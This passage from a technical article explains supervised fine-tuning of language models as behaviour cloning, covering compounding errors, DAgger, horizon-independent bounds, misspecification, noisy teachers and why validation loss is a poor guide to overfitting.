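# Supervised fine-tuning as behaviour cloning: overfitting, poor out-of-domain generalisation and the comparison with on-policy training

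## Fine-tuning on demonstrations and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, so developers add those behaviours by fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy example responses to prompts. In reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

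SFT is the language-model form of behaviour cloning, a method from robotics in which a machine learns to act by predicting what a skilled human did in each situation. Many researchers attribute SFT's weaknesses to this origin. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual argument that SFT, because it is an off-policy method akin to behaviour cloning, tends to overfit and to generalise poorly outside its training domain, especially when data is limited. This argument combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

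### Text generation as a series of decisions

Both kinds of fine-tuning can be described as what RL researchers call a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to each possible action in each state. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example: from the state "The color of the sky", the action "is" leads to the state "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" completes the sentence. The next state is always the old text with one token added, so the process is deterministic and its rule is known in advance, whereas a robot's next state depends on friction and other drivers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, build their theory on this property. Because the model can only append, a bad token remains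 part of the state for every later decision and can lead to more errors, a problem known as compounding error.

A complete output sampled from the model is a rollout, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon. What counts as one decision is partly a choice. In his post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that many implementations treat the whole response as a single action with a single score, which makes the horizon one. For a model that runs code or browses the web, counting each turn as a decision is often more natural. The text then no longer grows only by what the model writes, because it also includes the tool's replies, which the model does not control.

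### The supervised loss is behaviour cloning

Suppose a demonstrator has written a response of T tokens, a₁ to a_T. Write sₜ for the prompt plus the demonstrated tokens before position t, and π for the model's probabilities. Then

SFT loss = −[log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(a_T | s_T)]

Take Sun's sentence as a three-token response, counting the marker that ends the text as a token, and suppose the model starts with these probabilities:

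| State | Demonstrated action | Model's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color of the sky | is | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| The color of the sky is | blue | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| The color of the sky is blue | end of text | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The total is 1.83, which is minus the logarithm of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, the probability that the model would write the whole response unaided. Each row pairs a situation the demonstrator met with the action the demonstrator took, and training consists of predicting the action from the situation. This is the definition of behaviour cloning, so supervised fine-tuning is exactly equivalent to it. In the second row, training continues from "is" even if the model gives "was" a higher probability after "sky", so the model gets no practice at continuing from its own words.

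Surveys such as *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) usually credit the idea of behaviour cloning to Dean Pomerleau's road-following network. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) trained a small neural network on simulated road images to steer a van. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a person at the wheel. Its input was a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, its target was the direction in which the person was steering, and about five minutes of driving was enough to train it. The name has a different origin. In *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, Sammut (1996) uses "clones" for programs derived from recordings of skilled operators, and credits the first demonstration of behavioural cloning to Michie, Bain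 and Hayes-Michie, who applied it to balancing a pole in 1990.

SFT is off-policy, meaning that the training outputs come from a source other than the current model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that responses written by another model, or by an earlier version of the same one, are still external to the model being trained. How much the outputs differ from what the current model would write depends on the source. A recent checkpoint writes much like the current model, but a human expert may write very differently.

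### The reinforcement-learning objective

RL fine-tuning starts from a model π₀ and looks for a policy π that maximises

average reward of responses sampled from π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The reward comes from a reward model, which is a learned scorer, or from a verifier, which applies a rule such as checking the final answer. The second term penalises distance from the starting model, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

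No demonstrated response exists to raise, so the gradient has to come from the samples. The trick, which Lambert derives in full, is that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. A sum over every possible response then becomes an average over the responses the model happened to write. Leaving the penalty aside, each sampled response contributes

policy-gradient loss = −A × [log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + log π(a_T | s_T)]

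Here A is the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. One simple estimate is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect.

Suppose the model samples two continuations of "The color of the sky", and a verifier gives "is blue" a reward of 1 and "is green" a reward of 0. Their advantages are +1 and −1. The word "is" follows the same text in both, so its two gradient contributions cancel, and the update comes from the choice of colour and what follows it.

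The bracket in this loss is the same as in the SFT loss. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SFT as a policy gradient whose samples come from a fixed dataset and whose advantage is always 1. The two methods still differ in who produces the outputs, the demonstrator or the model, and in whether training targets bad outputs. SFT lowers the probability of everything it does not raise, since probabilities must sum to one, but it does so indiscriminately, so "azure" can become less likely along with "green". RL lowers the probability of particular responses that the model wrote and that scored poorly.

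These differences do not always occur together. In rejection sampling, developers sample responses from a model, keep the good ones and run ordinary SFT on them. The training data are then the model's own outputs, but nothing trains the model against the bad ones. A comparison of plain SFT with full RL changes both things at once. It also adds a scorer, which may provide information that the demonstrations do not contain, so the comparison cannot show which change caused a difference in results.

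SFT can also be written as RL in a second way, which Jiang and colleagues take from earlier work. The model samples its own responses and receives a reward only when it reproduces the demonstration word for word. The reward is one divided by the probability of that response, so it is 1/0.16, or 6.25, for the example above, and a million for a response the model would write once in a million tries. The larger reward exactly offsets the rarity of the match, so the gradient is the same as in SFT. Written this way, SFT has an odd implicit reward, which is zero for a good paraphrase and larger for demonstrations the model was less likely to write.

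In practice, "on-policy" is also a matter of degree. Lambert observes that strict on-policy training is slow, because the hardware sits idle while the longest responses finish, and that recent language-model results all come from samples generated by slightly older versions of the model. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compensate by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it, and by limiting how much that ratio can affect an update. A sample from a few updates ago is still far closer to what the current model would produce than a typical human demonstration is.

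### Forward and reverse KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value. If P is the target and Q is the model, KL(P ‖ Q) is the forward direction and KL(Q ‖ P) is the reverse.

Suppose the target gives two possible answers, "blue" and "grey", a probability of 0.5 each. A model that gives "blue" 0.99 and "grey" 0.01 has a forward KL of 1.61 and a reverse KL of 0.64. If the model drops "grey" altogether, the forward KL becomes infinite, while the reverse KL only rises to 0.69. If instead the target gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the model gives each answer 0.5, the forward KL is 0.64 and the reverse KL is 1.61. Forward KL is called "mass-covering" because it penalises a model for missing what the target does,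 and reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because it penalises a model for doing what the target almost never does.

SFT minimises the forward KL from the data to the model, because that divergence equals the average SFT loss minus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* that the RL objective is a reverse KL. Its target is the starting model π₀ with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If π₀ gives the right answer a probability of 0.1, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the target probability is 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.94 at β = 0.2. A response with zero probability under π₀ also has zero probability in the target, whatever its reward.

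The direction of the KL may not explain every difference between the methods. Both directions are zero only when the model matches the target exactly, so the direction matters only when the match is imperfect. SFT also trains the model towards the demonstrator, while RL trains it towards a reweighted copy of the model it started from, and this difference in targets seems at least as important. The identity also needs the penalty term, which developers increasingly leave out. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models of 2026, as trained without it. The objective is then the reward alone, and nothing in the formula keeps the model near its starting point. Whether on-policy sampling keeps it there anyway is an empirical question.

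### The usual order of training

In practice, nearly every recipe uses both methods, starting with SFT and continuing with RL. Lambert gives approximate sizes for the best-documented recipes. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, used about 10,000 instruction examples, mostly written by people. OpenAI then trained a reward model on human comparisons of responses and ran RL against it on 31,000 prompts, which is known as RL from human feedback. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, mainly written by other models, then about a million preference pairs, and finally RL against verifiers on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 in four stages: SFT on more than 100,000 samples from an earlier RL-trained model, large-scale RL, SFT on about 800,000 examples built largely by rejection sampling, and a last round of RL. Several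 recipes of 2026 start with general SFT, train a separate specialist for each domain with more SFT and RL, and merge the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes the outputs and the specialists score each token.

So a reported gain for "RL over SFT" often comes from comparing SFT followed by RL with SFT alone. The analogy with behaviour cloning fits best when SFT uses mostly human-written demonstrations, which describes InstructGPT much better than most later models.

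### Three separate failures

Overfitting means that the model fits its training demonstrations ever more closely while getting worse on new prompts of the same kind. A held-out set from the same source tests for it. Poor out-of-domain generalisation shows up only when the task itself changes. Lambert describes an experiment that trains models on a card game in which jack, queen and king all count as 10, then tests them with the same cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. A model could play unseen hands perfectly under the old rule and still fail under the new one. Forgetting is the loss of something the model could do before fine-tuning, as when training on card arithmetic damages its answers about history. Detecting it requires measuring the starting model too. The starting score also matters for the changed card game, because a fine-tuned model that scores below it has lost an ability, while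 one that scores above it but below an RL-trained model has only learned less that transfers.

Pomerleau encountered versions of all these problems when training a network to drive. A network trained on simulated roads with gentle bends had trouble with a sharp one. Pomerleau also warned that a long straight stretch during training would make the network "forget" curves and always steer straight ahead. This would be both overfitting to repetitive data and a loss of earlier learning, though of something learned minutes before rather than in pretraining. And because a competent driver keeps to the middle of the lane, the recordings contained no examples of getting back to it. Pomerleau addressed these problems by improving the training data, without using a reward. Software shifted each camera image sideways to make 14 more, corrected the steering direction to match, and kept a varied pool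 of 200 road scenes for training.

"Limited data" can also mean few prompts, few responses to each prompt, or little variety among either. If there is one response per prompt, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives that exact response a probability of 1. Minimising the loss therefore means memorising the demonstrations, and only early stopping or some other restraint prevents this. If there are few prompts, the loss doesn't specify how the model should behave on others. Even a large dataset can lack variety. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) reviews flight-simulator experiments in which three pilots produced about 90,000 recorded events, all from a single flight plan. The resulting autopilots could fail entirely in situations outside that experience. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues cite a model that performed comparably to much larger ones after fine-tuning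 on only 1,000 varied, high-quality examples.

Zhang and colleagues consider the case where good responses are scarce but similar prompts are easy to collect. SFT cannot use a prompt that lacks a response, but an on-policy method can if something is available to score the model's output. However, their main SFT dataset has 326,000 examples from 11 sources, far more than the handful of human demonstrations that "limited data" suggests.

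## How errors compound when a model imitates

An ordinary supervised learner is tested on inputs from the same source as its training data, but an imitator's own actions determine which inputs it faces next. A driving network that drifts towards the kerb must then steer from that position, and Pomerleau's recordings of competent drivers had no examples of that. Language-model researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because SFT gives a model no practice at continuing its own text. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) describe the fear that small inaccuracies in the next-token probabilities build up until the output no longer resembles the training data. Whether this must happen depends on assumptions about the demonstrator that the early theory did not distinguish.

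### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classical estimate. Suppose an imitator chooses a different action from the demonstrator in a fraction e of the situations the demonstrator meets, and each step adds a loss of at most 1. Over T steps, the imitator's expected total loss can exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²e.

The argument looks only at the first mistake. Before it, the imitator has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in a situation that the demonstrations cover, and e is a fair guide to its behaviour. After it, e gives no guidance, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. The error rates at the T separate steps add up to Te, and no first mistake can cost more than T steps, so the product T²e is an upper limit. If the error rate is the same at every step, a first mistake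 at step 1 costs T steps, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on, which gives

extra cost ≤ e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = e × T(T + 1)/2

or about half the general limit.

If an imitator has a probability e = 0.001 of making a mistake at each step of a task lasting T = 100 steps, it has a 9.5% chance of making at least one mistake. An imitator that never recovers from its first mistake loses 4.9 steps on average, while one that loses only the step on which it makes each mistake loses 0.1. When the task lasts 200 steps, the average loss rises nearly fourfold to 18.8 steps for the imitator that never recovers, and doubles to 0.2 for the one that does.

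Errors can compound in the way the bound allows. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence and errs with probability e whenever its previous output was correct. This happens when a model copies a single bit forward, because after one slip it copies the wrong bit until a second slip restores the right one. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 outputs at e = 0.001.

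### DAgger and recoverability

Pomerleau's shifted camera images were faked recoveries. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects real ones:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and supervised learning fits a first policy to the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task itself, mistakes included, while software records every situation it reaches.
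3. The demonstrator labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken there.
4. The new labels join all the earlier data, supervised learning fits a new policy to the whole set, and the process returns to step 2. After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

The loss is still the behaviour cloning loss, and only the situations are on-policy. In one variant, the demonstrator takes control part of the time in early rounds, so that a bad first policy does not fill the dataset with situations a better policy would never reach.

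DAgger's guarantee depends on recoverability. Let the learner take one wrong action and then hand control to the demonstrator for the rest of the episode. The recoverability parameter u is the most that this one action can add to the total cost, so a small u means that mistakes are easy to repair. Now start with the demonstrator in control throughout and give the learner one more step at a time. Each extra step adds cost only if the two disagree, and then adds at most u. Over the whole episode this comes to

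extra cost ≤ u × T × e

where e is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches. With u = 1 and the earlier numbers, the limit is 0.1 steps. But if a wrong action can ruin the whole episode, u is as large as T and the limit is T²e again. DAgger therefore protects against mistakes that a competent demonstrator could put right, and offers little against the others. The two values of e may also differ, since a clumsy learner reaches a wider range of situations than an expert does, and some of them may be harder to judge.

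Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered around a track that floats in space, and a linear controller learned from about 1,000 data points per lap. With plain behaviour cloning, more laps didn't make the controller fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the controller never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The demonstrator had always jumped from some way back, so the recordings never showed what to do from right beside it. The player trained with DAgger got stuck too, but its training then included labels for that situation, and it learned to get out.

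A third experiment, on handwriting, is closer to text. The program read about 6,600 words letter by letter and could use its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. It got 82% of letters right without the clue, 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain was much smaller than in the racing game because only a small part of the input depended on the previous guess, and earlier mistakes didn't affect the image of the next letter.

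### The horizon-independence result

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard reason to expect trouble from behaviour cloning on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this expectation depends on how the error is analysed. The older analysis bounds the per-step error achievable with n demonstrations, then multiplies it by T². Both parts of the analysis are tight separately, but with the log loss that SFT uses, their worst cases cannot occur together.

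The reason is that log loss scores whole demonstrations. A policy that departs from the demonstrator at some point in most episodes would also have departed from it in most of the n recordings, so training would have ruled that policy out. The n demonstrations therefore limit the chance that the imitator departs at all during an episode, however long the episode is. This chance is the same whether the demonstrator or the imitator is acting, since both visit the same situations until they first differ. The proof therefore doesn't need to move from the demonstrator's situations to the imitator's, which is the step that introduced the extra factor of T in the older argument.

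For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same situation, the result is

demonstrator's reward − imitator's reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible total reward for an episode, |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Π must include the demonstrator's policy. With R = 1, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand. A neural network can represent vastly more than a million policies, so the formula is useful mainly because it does not contain the episode length T.

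This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. An imitator with e = 0.001 that never recovers still loses 4.9 steps in 100, and would lose 368 in 1,000. But demonstrations ten times as long contain ten times as many decisions to learn from. If mistakes are independent across steps, keeping the chance of any mistake at 9.5% over 1,000 steps requires an e of 0.0001. The loss is then about 48 steps, so it has grown in proportion to the length.

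The horizon can still enter through |Π|. A transformer uses one set of weights at every position, so a longer output does not by itself enlarge the set of policies. If each step had its own separately trained policy, log|Π| would be a sum of T terms. Leaving out constants, and writing Πₜ for the policies available at one step, Foster and colleagues obtain these limits on the loss:

| | Same weights at every step | Separate policy for each step |
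|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R log\|Π\| / n | T R log\|Πₜ\| / n |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step | T log\|Π\| / n | T² log\|Πₜ\| / n |

DAgger keeps its theoretical advantage only in the right-hand column, where it can replace R with the recoverability parameter. In the left-hand column, which describes nearly all practical imitation learning, no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning for every task. Foster and colleagues prove this with a task on which every method, interactive or not, loses an amount of order T/n even though mistakes are easy to repair.

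The guarantee is weaker for human demonstrators because different people answer the same question differently, and one person may answer it differently on another day. When the demonstrator is random, the bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The bound still does not depend on T if each response receives one bounded score. If there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², but this is also true for interactive methods.

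To test the theory, Foster and colleagues used trained neural networks as demonstrators. Each imitator started from new random weights but had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator. They varied episode length from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider. As episodes got longer, the loss relative to the demonstrator stayed about the same for the walker and fell slightly for Beamrider.

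Foster and colleagues got a different result on their one language task, in which a small GPT-2-style transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. The transformer's loss rose with length. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy, and show in support that the demonstrator network's weights grew with length. On this account, loss rises because the task gets harder, not because errors compound. The distinction may matter little to someone who wants a reliable long answer, but the remedies differ, because collecting the model's own mistakes does not make a hard task simpler.

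Foster and colleagues also found cases where interaction helps for reasons unrelated to length. In one two-step task, the demonstrator's first move is random and so complicated that copying it takes very many demonstrations, but the second move can easily make up for a bad first one. Behaviour cloning has to copy the first move, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the second. They call the example somewhat contrived, though writing is a little like this, since many different openings can lead to a good answer.

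### When the model cannot copy the demonstrator

The assumption that Π contains the demonstrator's policy fails in the DAgger experiments. The Mario demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner was a set of linear classifiers that took their input from the screen. No amount of data would have made the learner match the demonstrator, which may partly explain why extra demonstrations helped so little.

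This condition is called misspecification, and Rohatgi and colleagues analysed its effect on next-token prediction. They measure the gap between two distributions with the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the distributions match. If the best available model is at a distance D from the demonstrator, next-token prediction can produce a model at a distance of order T × D, even with unlimited data.

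Suppose one demonstration in 1,000 comes from a writer whose style the model cannot reproduce, and each demonstration has 500 tokens. A model that copies the other 999 perfectly might incur an extra log loss of 7 on every token of the odd one, which averages 0.001 × 500 × 7 = 3.5 per demonstration. A compromise model that is slightly wrong everywhere, with an average extra loss of 0.005 per token, has a total of 500 × 0.005 = 2.5, so minimising the loss selects it. The first model would have been wrong only one time in 1,000, whereas the compromise model's small errors add up over 500 tokens until most of its outputs are distinguishable from the demonstrator's. This is the mass-covering tendency of forward KL again, and the resulting error grows with length.

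Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether a better loss could avoid the factor of T. No method that fits one token at a time can avoid it in the worst case, a limit they call the next-token prediction barrier. The limit applies even to some interactive algorithms in DAgger's family, so gathering on-policy data does not always remove the factor. An estimator that compares whole outputs avoids it using the same fixed demonstrations, but is impractical to compute. They also show that, given a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor by much for a simple class of linear models.

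The barrier theorem rests on a narrow example, however. The example uses a separate policy for each step, unlike a transformer, and its best policy misses the demonstrator by only 2 to the power −T, so a penalty of T times that amount is still tiny. The authors state this caveat and leave a stronger example as an open problem. The more modest finding about ordinary log loss, where the factor of T can appear at realistic sizes, is better supported.

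A robot with different sensors or limbs from its human teacher must make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that such a robot fundamentally needs to interact with its environment. This can be true even if fixed data contain enough information, as Rohatgi and colleagues found, because their result promises only a model almost as close to the demonstrator as the best one available. That is little help if even the best one is far from the demonstrator. For example, a robot that cannot walk like a person may be able to cross a room some other way, but it cannot learn how from recordings of people walking.

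For language models, the clearest case of misspecification is a small student trained on the outputs of a much larger teacher. A model may also be unable to reproduce human demonstrations, for instance when the writer consulted something the model cannot see.

### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

Misspecification does not explain why on-policy distillation often beats SFT even when the teacher has the same architecture as the student, so that the student could in principle copy it exactly. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suggest that the cause is noise in the teacher. In their model, the learner is meant to match a clean expert but has access only to a noisy one. At each step, with probability 1 − η, the noisy expert acts as the clean one would. Otherwise, it samples an action from a noise distribution.

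If the learner has only recordings, the number it needs is of order

(1 − η)^−(T+2) × log|Π| / ε

where ε is the gap in performance it will accept. This is exponential in the horizon. The noisy expert continues from its own slips, so a recording shows what the clean expert does at step T only if nothing went wrong earlier, which has a probability of about (1 − η)^T. With a 1% slip rate, 37% of 100-step recordings are clean. Among 1,000-step recordings, about one in 23,000 is. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method limited to recordings can avoid the exponential, even if it knows the noise rate exactly.

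With interaction, the learner performs the task itself and asks the noisy expert at every step what to do. An error in the expert's answer then corrupts one label but doesn't affect the rest of the episode. On the order of T² log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²) rounds are enough, which is within a factor of T of the best possible. If the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is spread over many actions and not too frequent, the number of rounds no longer depends on T, and the learner doesn't need to know the noise rate.

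In the first experiment, small transformers added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each running total. The clean expert was almost always right. The noisy expert had a 20% chance at each step of replacing the total with a random digit. After its first wrong total, it wrote only random digits, so about 0.3% of its demonstrations were correct throughout. Sriraman and colleagues compared SFT with two standard forms of on-policy distillation, one for each direction of the KL divergence, and with two versions of their own method, NAIL.

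With the clean expert, SFT learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory predicts. With the noisy expert, SFT and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, while both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. NAIL differs only slightly from standard distillation, which samples the student's tokens at random according to their probabilities, whereas NAIL always takes the most probable token. The teacher gave random answers whenever the student's text contained a wrong total, and random sampling from a half-trained student soon produces one. In this experiment, training on the model's own outputs therefore worked only with some control over their quality.

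Sriraman and colleagues also varied the number of totals and the noise rate. SFT got worse when demonstrations were long and noisy, but in some intermediate settings it learned faster from slightly noisy data than from clean data. They suggest that errors in the demonstrations exposed the student to situations it would otherwise never have seen.

The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The teacher was the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which scored 60% with ordinary sampling. The student was the 270-million-parameter version, which started at 9%. After training on 400,000 problems, the better on-policy methods brought the student to about 40%, well above SFT. Misspecification is a more likely cause of this gap than noise, because the student was much smaller than the teacher.

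For the noisy condition, Sriraman and colleagues raised the teacher's sampling temperature to 4, which flattens its probabilities so much that the output often degenerates into random characters. This teacher scored 0%, and so did the students trained from it with SFT or standard on-policy distillation. Training with the reverse-KL version of NAIL still improved the student. The authors give conflicting accounts of the forward-KL version. In the main text they credit only the reverse-KL version with any success, but in the appendix they report that both ended above the student's starting accuracy.

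The theorem plausibly describes long chains of reasoning sampled from an imperfect model, where one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. It fits human demonstrations less well. A person who makes a mistake on the third line of a solution often notices, or at least carries on sensibly rather than writing random characters. Developers can also check and edit demonstrations before training, which moves the data closer to the clean expert. The remedy also needs a teacher to respond at every token of every rollout, which is feasible for 400,000 problems only if the teacher is a model.

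### Recovery in text

An answer usually gets a single score, so a mistake can lose at most that score. The expected loss therefore depends on the chance that the answer contains a mistake the model cannot recover from. If every token independently had a 0.001 chance of such a mistake, 9.5% of 100-token answers would fail, as would 63% of 1,000-token answers and practically all 10,000-token answers. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, Yann LeCun and others have speculated that error amplification is a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. However, this calculation assumes that every mistake makes the answer fail, and many mistakes in text do not.

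A model cannot delete a token, but it can write that the last line was wrong and give the right one. If the scorer checks only the final answer, the mistake just adds a few tokens, and the recoverability parameter is close to zero. The two synthetic language tasks above do not allow such corrections. A wrong closing bracket makes the whole string invalid, and the noisy addition task is designed so that a wrong total turns the teacher's later answers into noise. Mistakes therefore do more damage in both experiments than in ordinary reasoning in prose.

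A model may be able to write a correction but fail to recognise when one is needed. Recoverability is defined by what the demonstrator would do after taking over, and a human expert would usually spot the error. The model has to spot it unaided, and polished demonstrations give it no practice because they contain no errors. Editing errors out of the demonstrations addresses the noisy-expert problem but also removes every example of recovery. If the errors are left in, SFT raises their probability along with that of every other demonstrated token, unless developers exclude them from the loss.

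A pretrained language model has an advantage over the racing-game controller, which was trained only on recorded laps. The model's pretraining text includes errata, arguments and debugging sessions, so it contains many examples of people correcting mistakes. How much of the model's ability to correct mistakes remains after fine-tuning on error-free answers is an empirical question that none of these theorems or experiments addresses.

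A model can't correct some errors with later text, whatever it has learned. If it starts to give dangerous instructions and then retracts them, the reader still has the instructions. For refusals and confidentiality, the recoverability parameter can be as large as the whole reward, so the pessimistic version of the classical argument fits these cases better than it fits arithmetic.

When a model writes a single answer, developers can produce the situations it will face by sampling from it. In an agent task with many turns, those situations also depend on the tools' replies. An expert who always types the right file path never sees a "file not found" message, so the expert's transcripts contain neither the message nor a sensible response to it. When a model trained on those transcripts first types a wrong command, it therefore sees a kind of text that its fine-tuning data lack. It can at least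 tell from the message that something went wrong, whereas a silent slip in a derivation gives no such signal. Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. Opening the wrong file wastes a turn, while deleting it or sending an email to the wrong person may be irreversible.

Foster and colleagues' theorem still avoids the quadratic bound when the environment responds at random, as tools may, provided its other conditions hold. Those conditions are less likely to hold in agent work. A person at a computer sees windows and remembers conversations that the transcript omits, much as the Mario planner saw the game's internal state, and a session of several hours gives many chances for mistakes. This favours training on situations that the agent reaches by itself, for example with DAgger-style labels from a teacher. However, none of the experiments above had a language model use tools over many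 turns, so for such agents this is still a prediction from theory.

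## Overfitting a small set of demonstrations

A model that has only a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations usually trains on each of them several times, once per epoch. With more epochs, the training loss falls towards zero, while the validation loss, which is the same loss on demonstrations kept out of training, falls at first and then rises. The answers of a model that generates its own text can keep improving long after this rise begins, so the rise is a poor signal to stop training, although it is the usual one in much of machine learning.

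### Why loss and behaviour can part

Validation loss measures how much probability the model gives to one particular response. In the earlier example, "blue" and "grey" are equally good answers, and a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the loss rises to 2.31, although the model still writes only good answers.

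Extra confidence can even help, because small chances of a bad token add up over a long answer, and sharpening the probabilities reduces them. But it also suppresses harmless alternatives, which the loss penalises heavily. A single held-out token that the model gives a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total loss.

The average loss weights every token equally, although some matter more than others. The marker that ends a 10,000-token solution has a weight of one ten-thousandth, but a model that never produces it never delivers an answer. The loss is also computed on the demonstrator's text, so it does not measure how errors compound when the model generates its own text.

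All this is consistent with Foster and colleagues' guarantee that a model that closely matches the demonstrator will perform about as well, because the guarantee does not imply that a model that matches poorly need perform badly. So a rising validation loss does not by itself establish overfitting in the sense that matters here, which is worse answers to new prompts of the same kind.

### InstructGPT and LIMA

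In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the InstructGPT models on human demonstrations for 16 epochs. The models overfit, with validation loss rising after the first epoch, but further epochs still improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings of the answers. The team therefore chose its final SFT model by reward-model score.

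In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues reported a similar result with a much smaller dataset. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on 1,000 examples, most of which people had written, either on forums and how-to sites or for the project. Loss on held-out answers rose while the quality of the model's own answers improved, so they ignored the loss and picked checkpoints (saved copies of the model) by hand between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts. Human judges rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it style and format.

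These two cases are still the most relevant to human demonstrations, because people wrote most of the training answers and judged the results. But neither team set out to explain the effect, and both tested their models on ordinary requests to an assistant. A model can learn a tone and a layout from 1,000 examples without learning how to handle situations unlike any of them.

### The same effect in a simulated robot

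Robotics researchers had also noticed that cloned policies improve as they overfit, but human recordings are expensive and hard to control. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) reproduced the effect in simulation. To imitate human demonstrations, their scripted ones combine smooth movements along narrow paths, actions that follow an earlier plan, varied strategies, and occasional mistakes followed by recoveries. They used flow matching to train a neural network to turn random noise into short sequences of arm movements like those in the demonstrations.

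On two tasks, with 10,000 and 30,000 recorded episodes, the validation loss reached its minimum and then kept climbing, while the success rate generally held or rose. Stopping training at the minimum would have produced a substantially worse policy. More surprisingly, policies trained on 10,000 episodes beat those trained on 50,000 on one task and those trained on 30,000 on another, by a small but statistically significant margin. Earlier reports attributed such reversals to differences between the datasets. That explanation fails here because every episode came from the same distribution and the result held on average over four independent samples of each size.

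Park and Levine considered three explanations. One was that they were measuring the wrong loss. The flow-matching loss measures error at the intermediate steps from noise to action, so they also measured the squared error of the finished actions. This tracked success better, but levelled off while success was still rising and did not fully account for the reversal with dataset size. A second explanation was that the network was too small to fit the larger dataset. Networks four times as large, with 540 million parameters, showed the same reversal, so limited capacity cannot be the whole cause.

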